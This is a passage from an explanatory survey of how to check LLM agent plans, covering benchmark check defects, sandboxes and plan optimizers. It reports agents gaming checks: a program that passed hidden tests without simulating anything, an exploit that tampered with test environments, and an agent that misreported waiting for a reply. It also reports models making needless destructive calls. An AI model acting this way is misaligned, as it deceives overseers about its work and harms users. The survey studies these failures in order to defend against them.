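| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% |

VeriMAP did best on all five benchmarks, though its lead over GPT-4.1 alone was very small on the competition problems. Replanning accounted for about nine points each on the competition problems and BigCodeBench-Hard. The results were less consistent with other planners. On MultiHopRAG, the general LLM check beat VeriMAP by 10 points with o3 as the planner and by 14 with Claude Sonnet 4.

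One competition problem shows what a specific test can add. It asks for a value of x at which this equation has no solution for any a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and the executor gave both values as answers. The general LLM check accepted them. VeriMAP's test substituted each value into the equation. The left side is always 16 at x = 2, so no value of a solves the equation, but it is always 0 at x = −2, so every value of a does. The test rejected −2, and the executor corrected its answer.

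On math problems, most of the wrong answers VeriMAP returned had passed its tests. On GSM8K, 6.4% of answers were wrong, and the reported false-pass rate, which counts wrong answers that passed, is also 6.4%. On the competition problems, 58.8% were wrong and the false-pass rate is 55.4%. These rates appear to be shares of all tasks, so nearly every remaining math error had passed the tests. This is partly a selection effect, because VeriMAP retries whatever the tests reject. Even so, the test results were little help in telling which of the hard problems it had solved. The tests did better at programming, where they caught most of the remaining wrong answers but also rejected correct code in about a fifth of tasks.

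### Checking preconditions at each call

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes CGAP, a system that checks each tool call before it runs. CGAP turns the list of available tools into a PDDL model without using an LLM. A tool's required inputs become preconditions and its outputs become effects. An LLM turns the user's request into one goal per requested result, and a classical planner finds a sequence of tools that reaches those goals.

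During the run, an LLM must choose the inputs for each call by pointing to a source, such as a passage in the user's message or a field in an earlier tool response. A fixed program then copies or converts the value. Before the call, the system checks the preconditions, the format and sources of the inputs, and whether the application's rules authorize the call. A requested result counts as complete only after a successful call has passed a set of fixed checks and an LLM verifier has accepted it.

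The paper's first proposition states that, in every run:

- the preconditions of each call hold in the system's recorded state when it makes the call;
- every input comes from a cited source, possibly through a fixed conversion, or is a configured default;
- every completed result has an accepted record of its own successful call.

By the second proposition, every run that completes the request corresponds to a valid plan in the PDDL model. So if an exhaustive search finds no plan, no sequence of calls that the system allows can complete the request.

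These guarantees hold whatever the LLMs propose, but only for the compiled model of the tools. If a tool returns something useful that its description doesn't mention, the system can't use it and may declare a feasible request impossible. The compiled model also records only that a value is available, not whom it belongs to. In the invoice plan, looking up Acme's email address would make "email address" available. That would satisfy the precondition for sending Corbin a reminder, even if the LLM cited Acme's address as the source. The verifier might notice the mistake, but only after the call has sent Corbin's reminder to Acme.

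CGAP beat an ordinary tool-calling agent in all 15 comparisons across three models and four benchmarks. The clearest evidence for enforcing preconditions comes from tasks where tools work only under certain conditions, such as needing mobile service to send a message from a phone. With the small model gpt-oss-20b, the ordinary agent scored 62.8 on these tasks. Adding the researchers' hand-written precondition rules to its prompt raised the score to 79.6, and CGAP, which enforced the same rules, reached 98.4. In a simulated shop, where CGAP had no such rules, GPT-5 mini solved 73.7% of tasks with CGAP and 64.9% without it. More than a quarter of the tasks therefore failed with CGAP, even though every run had the proven properties.

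### Stopping, retrying and replanning

A system that detects a problem can stop, try the step again or make a new plan. Any of these is safe when the step only writes a draft, since the system can throw a bad draft away, but it can't take back an email it has sent. The simplest precaution is to put the checks before the step that can't be undone, so in the invoice plan, the system should draft and check all the reminders before it sends any.

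If the connection drops before the mail server confirms Acme's reminder, the server may or may not have received the message. Retrying "send" could then give Acme two reminders, and not retrying could leave it with none.

Programmers usually solve this with an idempotence key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that this can fail when a language model rewrites the request on each attempt. If the key were computed from the reminder's text, it would change with the wording. Ordinary code could instead build the key from the invoice number and the date, so that it stays the same on every attempt. This would prevent duplicate reminders as long as the mail service checks the key.

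Restoring an earlier saved state doesn't undo outside effects either. The same paper cites work showing that agents restored from a checkpoint can repeat payments they have already made. VeriMAP starts each new plan from the beginning, which is harmless for mathematics problems. But in the invoice plan, if the fortieth reminder failed every test, the system would replan and send the first 39 again, unless the new plan accounted for the ones already sent.

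When an agent replans, it also has to drop the belief that caused the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues used an LLM to annotate 95 failed runs. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. Agents tried to recover in 34 runs, and no attempt fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the false belief. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

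These numbers make recovery look worse than it is because the sample contains only failures. A run that recovered fully would probably have succeeded and been left out. No human has systematically checked the annotations against the runs. The observation about ignored evidence is still useful because it suggests that many failing runs already contain the information needed to stop them.

### Refusing to guess

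Sometimes it is safest to stop before the run. TraceCompiler (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) uses an LLM to turn records of past runs into a reusable workflow. In one case, agents had used the songs on a to-do list to change a Spotify playlist three times. The exported records used one name for both adding and removing songs, and the agents had read the instructions for both, so nothing in the records showed which they had done. A wrong guess could delete songs the user wanted to keep, so TraceCompiler reported the ambiguity and produced no workflow. Records that kept the original call names would probably have shown which action the agents took.

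In another case, the agents requested money through the payment app Venmo. They found the recipient among the user's Venmo friends in two runs and in the phone's contacts in the third. TraceCompiler cut the 34 calls across the three runs to 11, but left the choice of address book to a model because the records didn't show what had determined it. The researchers then tested the workflow on each run in turn, allowing it to use only the lookup methods from the other two. It passed all seven tests in two of these trials. In the other, it could search only the friends list, which didn't contain the recipient. It asked for help instead of requesting money from someone else, and passed one of the seven tests.

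That trial counts as a failure in the score, but stopping was the right decision. The evidence is limited, however, because El Yadouni and Li compiled only two kinds of task, wrote some of the test program's rules by hand, and don't report how often TraceCompiler refuses.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A programmed check during a run compares recorded facts with stated conditions, so a run passes if it breaks none of them. The faulty invoice plan can pass because every tool call succeeds, every input has a source, every draft has the right total and every reminder has a record of delivery. A check that each recipient has an invoice more than 30 days past its due date would stop the plan, but only if someone wrote that check and used the right date.

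*OntoPlan* (2026) describes a planning system for robots that failed 17 of 150 tasks. The system returned no plan for one of them. In the other 16, the robot could carry out every action without a precondition failure, but the result was not what the user had asked for. In 13 of the 17 failures, the system had matched the user's words to the wrong object or place, and in two it had left out part of the goal.

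Some omissions are hard to anticipate. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent that was logged into a company chat as an administrator and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The chat program accepted both the renaming and the message. A rule against renaming accounts would have prevented the first mistake, but few people would think to write one for a task about finding code.

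A language model that watches the run can partly make up for this, because it can object to things that no rule mentions. If it can read the firm's email, it might notice that Acme is disputing an invoice and hold back the reminder. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimated that an independent judge reading the ignored evidence could have caught 74% of the failures they studied, but they didn't rerun any with such a judge. The model's objections would still be guesses about what the owner wants.

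## How can one tell from a finished run that the goal was achieved?

The faulty invoice plan can pass every check during the run, so the owner also has to examine the run after it ends. A process check covers what the agent did, such as which tools it called, and an outcome check covers the result, such as which customers now have a reminder.

### Expected tools and final databases

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, offers a process check called Plan Validation, which takes place after the run despite its name. Microsoft's *Configure tests in Copilot Studio Kit* explains that the developer lists the tools the agent should use and sets a threshold, such as 80%. The run passes if the transcript shows that the agent used at least that share of the listed tools. The order of the calls and the use of extra tools don't affect the result.

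Leibowitz (2025), in *Introducing Plan Validation in Copilot Studio Kit*, describes a user asking an agent for parks in Colorado with interesting things to do and a proper place to camp. Two runs gave similar answers, but one never called the campground tool and filled in the camping details from the model's general knowledge. Those campgrounds might be closed or not exist, and a reader couldn't tell from the answer.

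*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) checks outcomes. An agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program tests whether the database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks, it also tests whether the agent's messages contain required facts, such as a refund amount. This only works if each task has exactly one correct final state, which the owner's ambiguous request about "overdue" invoices lacks. The researchers therefore kept rewriting the customers' instructions until they were sure no ambiguity was left.

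A run of the invoice plan can pass either check and fail the other. The faulty twin calls all five expected tools, so it passes Plan Validation even at a threshold of 100%. But it reminds customers whose invoices aren't yet 30 days overdue, which a comparison with the correct list of reminders would show. At a threshold of 80%, a run that skipped the filter would also pass Plan Validation.

Now suppose a run skips the filter on a day when every unpaid invoice happens to be more than 30 days overdue. The process check fails at 100%, yet exactly the right customers get a reminder, so an outcome check is better evidence about this run. The failed process check is still a useful warning about later runs, because the same omission will cause wrong reminders as soon as somebody has a newer unpaid invoice. But a process check can also raise false alarms, for example if a better plan loads and filters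 the invoices with a single database query.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard changed

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard ranks models by how well they call functions, which here means tools. It began with tests of form. A parser turns the model's call into a syntax tree, which shows the function's name and each argument, and a program compares the tree with a reference. Later tests executed the call. In September 2024, Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, released a version with conversations of several turns, which it judges by the resulting state:

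1. A program runs the model's calls on simulated services, such as a file system or a travel agency, and runs the reference calls on a second copy.
2. After each turn, it tests whether the visible state of the two copies is the same.
3. It also tests whether every result that the reference calls returned appears among the model's results.

A model can take a different route from the reference and still pass. *Switchcraft* (2026) notes that a model gets credit even if it makes a mistake and corrects it within the turn.

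*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the best models excel at single calls but still struggle with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on earlier results. For example, the benchmark-tracking site LLM Reference lists GLM-4.6 at 87.56% on one set of syntax-tree tests and 68.00% on the conversations.

The length of the conversations could account for this whole gap, so the gap is not necessarily the share of well-formed calls that achieve nothing. A conversation passes only if every turn passes, and the basic conversations average 3.7 turns. If each turn succeeded independently 87.56% of the time, only about 61% of conversations would pass (0.8756^3.7).

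The state check also misses destructive calls that leave the final state unchanged. A model that deletes a file and creates it again leaves the same state as one that never touched it, so the official check treats them alike. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, replayed logged conversations and examined the calls themselves. They counted a call as destructive if it affects other people or cannot be undone, such as deleting a file, sending a message or paying for something.

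On the basic conversations, the top open model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, passed the official check 77.0% of the time. Its score fell to 62.5% when Kovalenko and Redchych also required that it make no destructive call beyond those the task needed, because 29 of the 154 conversations it had passed included such a call. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 71.5% to 69.0%, which put it in the lead. The four annotators who decided which functions were destructive disagreed about some of them, but Llama-xLAM-2-8B's score dropped by at least 14 points under every version of the list.

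The official check also penalises caution. In 322 of the 734 reference turns, the correct solution makes a destructive call without first asking the user. The simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers questions, so a model that stops to ask "Shall I delete this?" fails the turn.

### Outcome checks err in both directions

An outcome check can accept a bad result or reject a good one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. In many of these tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and refusing leaves the database unchanged. Yao and colleagues had measured about 35% for GPT-4o on the same tasks.

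In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited the checks of several benchmarks by running them on results whose correctness they knew. For τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, they altered each task's reference solution. They removed one step or slightly changed one argument to create a near miss, which the check should reject. They also added a harmless call that only reads data to create an equivalent solution, which the check should accept.

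| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 tasks accept a near miss; 23 others give full marks for doing nothing |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong result or reject a right one |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks when part of the reference fix is missing |
| MCP-Atlas (an LLM judges answers) | 500 | 72 tasks get different verdicts on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |

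One task in Agents' Last Exam requires the agent to assign transactions to customers. The check compares only five totals, not the individual assignments, so the agent gets full marks even if it assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". A check that only counted the invoice plan's reminders would have the same weakness.

Most of the defects that Zhang and colleagues found made the checks too lenient, but checks are often too strict as well. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong, mostly because the check rejected acceptable behaviour.

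The best-known example of overly strict checks is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. An agent's patch is accepted if it passes the tests that came with the original human fix. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems had errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

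OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions, so a fix that uses any other name fails.
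- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that nobody had asked for. One description mentions a single bug, but the original patch fixed three, and the tests cover all of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI selected because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. That is still 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500 in the benchmark.

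OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Another way to assess an outcome check is to compare its results with the judgements of people who would have to use or maintain the work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them (add them to the project). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and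 accepted only 68% of them, so their judgement was noisy too. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' merge rates by 0.68.

After the adjustment, the merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, while others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Whether a clumsy patch that fixes the bug counts as a failure depends on the goal. It would satisfy a user who only wants the bug gone, but not a maintainer who has to look after the code for years.

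METR found few valid patches that failed the tests. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, and only one issue had a valid patch. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, since a test strict enough to reject correct fixes can also reject incorrect ones. METR's study is also limited because its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no model could revise its patch after feedback, whereas human contributors usually do.

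### Passing the check without doing the task

A check becomes less reliable when an agent optimizes for it. Training, or repeated revision after failed attempts, favours whatever passes, whether or not the task was done. If there is an easier way to pass than doing the task, the agent will tend to find it. For example, an agent rewarded when every overdue invoice has a reminder could mark the invoices as paid instead of sending reminders.

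In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), coding agents had to rebuild scientific software from written specifications. One task called for a simulation of fluid flow, which normally divides space into a grid and computes the flow from cell to cell. One 134-line program had no grid. It evaluated exact solutions given in the specification, and it reported one measure of error as zero without calculating it. The researchers renamed one output field, left the calculations unchanged and ran the hidden checks again, and the program passed all of them. The paper doesn't claim that the agent meant to cheat.

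A lenient check can do damage even without training. Suppose that an agent solves a hard task in 1% of its attempts, and that the check accepts every correct result and 5% of wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the accepted result is correct only

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

of the time, and allowing more attempts doesn't improve this. With a check that rejected half of the correct results and all the wrong ones, the agent would need about 200 attempts on average instead of about 17, but the accepted result would always be correct. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) makes a similar point about training, where accepting bad results can reinforce them, while rejecting good ones may only slow learning.

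The agent should also be unable to tamper with the check. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three programming benchmarks without solving a single task. The exploit worked because the benchmarks ran their tests in an environment that the agent could modify and then relied on the output. To make cheating harder, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix.

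### What repeated success supports

One good result could be luck, so an owner might want to see many. Suppose each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

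| Successful runs in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 52 (a year of weekly runs) | about 6% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A perfect year of weekly invoice runs is thus compatible with three bad runs in the next year. The rule also applies to the checks. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, the WorkArena benchmark had no wrong verdicts among 24 audited failures, but its true error rate could still be about 12%.

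The bound assumes that the owner would notice every failure. If the outcome check catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Half is realistic for a weak check. On the 33 τ²-bench tasks whose checks accept some near misses, the checks caught 53% of the near misses on average.

It also assumes the runs are independent, so a hundred correct drafts from one batch are weaker evidence than a hundred from separate weeks.

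Finally, the bound holds only for cases like those tested. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance, pass^8 would be about 2% (0.61⁸). The agent must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and very unreliable on others, so a long run of successes on an easy task would have been little evidence of how it would do on a hard one.

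Suppose the invoice plan works perfectly for a year in which the firm never has more than 100 unpaid invoices. That year is no evidence about the first week with 101, when an accounting system that returns 100 at a time leaves one out. Replacing the drafting model also limits what earlier runs can show, because they used a different model.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Checking the outcome after an agent sends reminders can show that they went to the wrong customers, but by then the owner can only apologise. When an action can't be undone, the system has to check the result before it takes effect.

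An agent can ask for permission, but models rarely do so on their own. Kovalenko and Redchych ran a version of the Berkeley tests in which the simulated user answers questions. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six with every such call confirmed. Most of the models' questions were requests for clarification. An owner who wants an approval step should build it into the plan rather than rely on the model to ask.

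The owner could also try the plan in a sandbox, where its actions have no outside effects. The plan would run on a copy of the accounting data, with a mail program that stores messages instead of sending them. The owner or a script could then compare the stored messages with the list of customers who should get one. If the faulty twin wrote to a customer with 60 days to pay, that message would be among the stored ones, and the customer would not receive it.

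A sandbox also lets people test rare cases on purpose, such as 101 unpaid invoices or a mail server that fails halfway through. This addresses part of the problem with the 3/n bound, since the owner can test cases that don't come up in ordinary weeks, though someone still has to think of them.

The trial can give the wrong result if the simulation is inaccurate. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a clinical benchmark in which a tool reports writing a record that it never writes, and the check accepts the report as evidence. A check on the invoice plan should therefore read the stored messages, not the mail tool's report that it sent them. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, propose having a language model simulate the services because exact simulations are costly to build, but that model can also make mistakes.

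Even an accurate sandbox can't guarantee that the real run will achieve the goal, because the drafting model may write different messages the second time and Acme may pay in between. The owner can avoid the first problem by sending the stored messages that passed the check instead of running the plan again. To avoid the second, the system has to look up each customer's payments again just before sending.

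## How can one tell whether a working plan is also a good one?

Suppose a sandbox trial shows that the invoice plan reminds exactly the right customers. Another plan might still do the same work for much less money. A plan's correctness depends only on the plan and its goal, but its optimality also depends on how it compares with every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. That comparison needs a chosen measure, such as money or time, because the cheapest plan may not be the fastest.

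### The same reminders after 50 times as many calls

Suppose a larger firm has 10,000 unpaid invoices, each for a different customer, and 200 of them are more than 30 days overdue. One version of the plan filters the invoices and then drafts reminders for those 200. The other drafts a reminder for every invoice and then throws away the other 9,800.

| | Filter first | Draft first |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model calls | 200 | 10,000 |
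| Cost at 1 cent per call | $2 | $100 |
| Drafting time at 2 seconds per call, one at a time | about 7 minutes | about 5.6 hours |
| Steps in the plan | 5 | 5 |
| Reminders sent | 200 | 200 |

Both versions pass every structural check, provided the filter can still read the due date once a draft is attached to the record. The factor of 50 is the number of invoices divided by the number overdue. If 9,900 invoices were overdue, the two plans would take almost the same amount of work. The compiler doesn't have access to the invoices, so it can't determine which case applies.

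You can tell without any data that the first plan is cheaper here, because the second makes all the same calls plus 9,800 more. But sometimes which plan is cheaper depends on the data. Suppose the due dates appear only in the text of contracts, so the filter also needs a language model, at a tenth of a cent per invoice. Filtering and then drafting costs $10 + $2 = $12. A merged step that reads the date and writes a draft in one call, at 1 cent each, costs $100. If all 10,000 invoices were overdue, the separate steps would cost $110 and the merged step would be cheaper. *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (Wei, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) lists this merger as one way to rewrite a plan, and warns that it may not save money when the filter is highly selective.

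### Money, time, steps and quality

Whether the merged step is better also depends on the measure. It needs 10,000 calls, compared with 10,200 for the separate steps, but it costs much more.

Price, running time and quality also combine differently across a plan's steps. *Abacus* (Russo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates a plan's price by adding the prices of its steps, and its running time by taking the time along the slowest path, since parallel branches overlap. It estimates quality by multiplying the steps' quality scores, so two steps at 90% give 81%. The number of steps is the easiest measure to compute, but it can be a poor guide. For example, the two invoice plans in the table have the same number of steps.

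With more than one measure, there may be no single best plan. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Here are three invoice plans with invented but plausible figures:

| Plan | Cost | Wrong drafts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, filter first | $0.20 | 10 |
| Large model, filter first | $2 | 2 |
| Large model, draft first | $100 | 2 |

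The third plan isn't Pareto-optimal, because the second makes no more mistakes and costs less. Neither of the first two is better on both cost and mistakes. The large model costs $1.80 more and avoids eight wrong drafts, so it is the better choice for an owner who would pay more than about 23 cents to avoid one. Most owners would, but that is a judgement about their business that measurement can't settle.

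On a task about legal contracts, Wei and colleagues found that accepting 2.07% lower accuracy cut the cost by 91.34%.

### Proving that a plan is the cheapest

In a finite domain model where every action has a known cost, and no cost is negative, a program can find the cheapest valid plan and prove that it is the cheapest. One standard method works as follows:

1. Start a list of partial plans with the empty plan, which costs nothing.
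2. Take the cheapest plan off the list. If it reaches the goal, stop.
3. Otherwise, extend it by each action that is possible next, and put the results on the list. If two plans lead to the same state, keep the cheaper one.

When the program stops, every plan left on the list has a cost at least as high as that of the plan it found. Adding actions to those plans can't lower their cost, so no plan with a lower cost exists.

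The proof applies only to plans built from the actions in the model. If the model requires a separate call for each reminder, 200 reminders need at least 200 calls, and the filter-first plan is optimal because it makes exactly 200. But a prompt could ask for 20 reminders at once, which would bring the total down to 10 calls, and a mail merge with a fixed template would need none. The program can't find either plan unless someone has added the action that plan uses to the model.

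Adding an action to the model can therefore make a plan suboptimal without making it invalid. If someone adds mail merge, for example, the old plan is still valid because each of its actions works as before, but it is no longer optimal because a better plan now exists.

### How often do language models find the best plan?

A language model's plans can be scored against a plan proven to be optimal. *Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) presents NL2Flow, a program that generates workflow problems. Each problem offers two to five services and requires a plan that runs one or two of them. A service can run only when all its inputs are known, and a missing value can be obtained from another service or by asking the user.

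NL2Flow writes each problem in English for the language model and in PDDL for a classical planner called K*. The planner finds the shortest plan, and the model's plan counts as optimal if it is valid and no longer than that. This measure counts a question to the user and a call to an expensive service as one step each.

Kang tested nine open models on 2,296 problems and told them to prefer shorter plans. On the problems that had a solution, the highest rates were 86% for valid plans and 69% for optimal ones. If both figures come from the same model and prompt, about a fifth of the valid plans were longer than necessary. Kang describes the problems as low in difficulty, and a classical planner solves them easily. But Kang tested older models, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

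Later results are better, though uneven. In *CostBench* (2025), agents must find the cheapest sequence of tool calls. GPT-4o completed 90% of the tasks but took the optimal path in only 14%, and it strayed further from that path than a simple greedy strategy did. GPT-5 matched the optimal path 96% of the time, but less than 75% of the time on longer sequences. The 96% is higher than GPT-5's completion rate of 92%, so the two rates evidently don't measure quite the same thing.

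These tests depend on knowing the best plan in advance, which requires a simplified world. In a similar test in the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, each tool has a stated price and the agent is told to assume that every tool works perfectly. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) calculates the lowest cost with a formula, which works because the standard problems have at most one goal per tower of blocks.

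Frontier models' success at finding valid plans doesn't carry over to optimal ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed Corrêa and colleagues' tests more often than the best classical planners did, but those tests accepted any valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners keep a decisive advantage in optimal planning, and that they know of no purely generative method that guarantees an optimal plan.

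### Optimizers that try plans on samples

Most agent plans have no domain model with costs, and nobody can derive a step's accuracy from its prompt. Database researchers have therefore built optimizers that run alternative plans on a small sample of the data and measure the results. These plans consist of semantic operators, which are data operations a user describes in ordinary language, such as "keep the emails about fraud".

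An early example is Palimpzest, which Liu, Russo and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Declarative System for Optimizing AI Workloads*. The user writes what the program should do and states a preference, such as the lowest cost with a quality of at least 0.8. The system generates possible plans, runs some on a sample, estimates the cost, time and quality of each, and picks one. In one of the paper's examples, the user searches for a modern, attractive home near MIT within a price range. Checking price and distance first avoids paying a model to look at photographs of homes that are too expensive. In the tests, one plan ran 3.3 times faster than the baseline and cost 2.9 times less, with better results.

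The number of possible plans quickly becomes too large to test them all. Abacus, Palimpzest's later optimizer, has about 2,800 ways to carry out one operation that transforms a document. They differ in which models they use, how much of the document the models see, and whether one model criticises another's answer. Three such operations in a row give about 22 billion combinations. Abacus therefore tests single operations instead of whole plans, drops those that look clearly worse than the best so far, and uses the rest of its budget to test the others. It then combines its estimates using the formulas for price, time and quality.

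Russo and colleagues tested it on medical reports, legal contracts and questions about text and images. Its plans scored 6.7% to 39.4% higher than those of the next best system, and were on average 10.8 times cheaper and 3.4 times faster.

DocETL (Shankar, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite the steps of the user's plan, for example by splitting one instruction to find 41 types of contract clause into 21 narrower ones. Another model writes criteria for a good result, rates each version's output on sample documents and compares the best six versions in pairs. The winning plans were 21% to 80% more accurate than the baselines, but this version of DocETL didn't try to reduce cost.

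Its successor, MOAR, does. It has more than 30 kinds of rewrite and tests complete plans on 40 documents. Wei and colleagues report that MOAR's accuracy was on average 27% higher than Abacus's on the four tasks that both systems could run. MOAR also matched Abacus's best accuracy at 55% of the cost on average, though the figure ranged from 0.3% on one task to 184% on another.

### What do these optimizers guarantee?

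| System | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Palimpzest | The plan that best fits the user's preference, according to estimates |
| Abacus | The best combination according to its estimates, if steps don't affect each other |
| DocETL | The plan that a model liked best on the sample |
| MOAR | The Pareto-optimal plans among those it tried, as measured on the sample |
| Stretto | A stated level of precision and recall with 95% probability, relative to a reference plan |

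Russo and colleagues prove that every part of a Pareto-optimal plan in Abacus is itself Pareto-optimal. If some part weren't, a better part could replace it and improve the whole plan. This lets Abacus discard inferior parts early. But the proof assumes that steps are independent, and they often aren't. Wei and colleagues give the example of a step that extracts evidence from police reports. Extracting short passages may look more accurate in a test of that step alone, but the next step may need the surrounding text to recognise duplicates.

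MOAR avoids this assumption by testing whole plans, but it can't test them all. Wei and colleagues call the true set of Pareto-optimal plans "unobservable", and Shankar and colleagues write that finding optimal pipelines is impossible, partly because the number of possible rewrites is infinite. MOAR's search may also stop too early to find the best plans. It found about a third of its most accurate plans in the last quarter of the search. On one medical task, a GPT-5 agent with the same list of rewrites but no search algorithm found a slightly more accurate plan, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

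The rewrites can also change what the plan does. Unlike a database's reordering of a query, splitting or merging prompts is not guaranteed to give the same answer. MOAR checks that a new plan has the right input and output format, but according to Wei and colleagues, nobody can formally verify that it keeps the meaning of the original prompts. A search for cheaper plans could therefore select one that costs less because it does a different task.

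*The Stretto Execution Engine for Semantic Data Systems* (Sanmartino, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest guarantee. The user sets targets for precision and recall. Stretto takes a random sample and compares each candidate plan's results with those of a "golden plan", which uses the best available model for every step. It accepts a candidate only if, given the sample, each target has at least a 95% probability of being met.

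In tests where the required probability was 95%, Stretto met its targets. The optimizer from LOTUS, an older system that gives guarantees for single steps, missed its recall target on 7.6% of queries and its precision target on 7.1%. Stretto was also 1.6 times faster on average. However, it guarantees only agreement with the golden plan, which itself sometimes misses the targets when measured against human labels. Stretto also looks for the lowest-cost plan that meets the targets, but Sanmartino and colleagues state that it isn't guaranteed to find it.

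### When the sample misleads

Samples can be unreliable when the relevant cases are rare. If 2% of invoices are overdue, a random sample of 40 contains no overdue invoices about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). From a sample with none, an optimizer would estimate that the filter-first plan never drafts anything, and it would have no evidence about the quality of the drafts.

Stretto's guarantee needs about as many cases as the rule of three requires, and only overdue invoices count as cases here. A sample of 100 invoices contains two overdue ones on average. If a cheap model does the filtering and finds both, that supports a recall of only 37%. To support 90%, the model would have to find all 28 overdue invoices in a sample of about 1,400. When there is too little evidence, Stretto falls back on the golden plan, which costs the owner more but keeps the guarantee.

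Abacus's estimates are sometimes wrong. When Russo and colleagues set a limit on cost, 7% to 8% of the chosen plans exceeded it. On the questions about text and images, plans chosen to minimise cost averaged $16.00, while plans chosen to maximise quality averaged $12.90. Costs varied so much between trials that the difference may be noise, but there was no sign of a saving. Even a carefully calibrated filter in *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) narrowly missed its accuracy target on one of 17 queries.

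MOAR's estimates held up fairly well on new documents, with accuracy differing by less than five percentage points on average, but those documents came from the same collection. Shankar and colleagues warn that a chosen plan can fail during the full run if some documents exceed the model's input limit, even when every document in the sample fits within it.

The measure of quality can be wrong too. Abacus and MOAR both used a medical benchmark in which the task is to identify the drug reactions described in a paper. MOAR's best plan scored 37.9%. Wei and colleagues had GPT-5 check the plan's apparent mistakes on 50 papers against the papers, and checked 50 of those verdicts by hand. Most of the apparent mistakes turned out to be errors in the answer key, and correcting the key raised the score to 97.5%. An optimizer that maximises the original score is partly learning to reproduce a faulty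 key, so small differences between systems on this benchmark are little evidence of which system is better.

### When models and prices change

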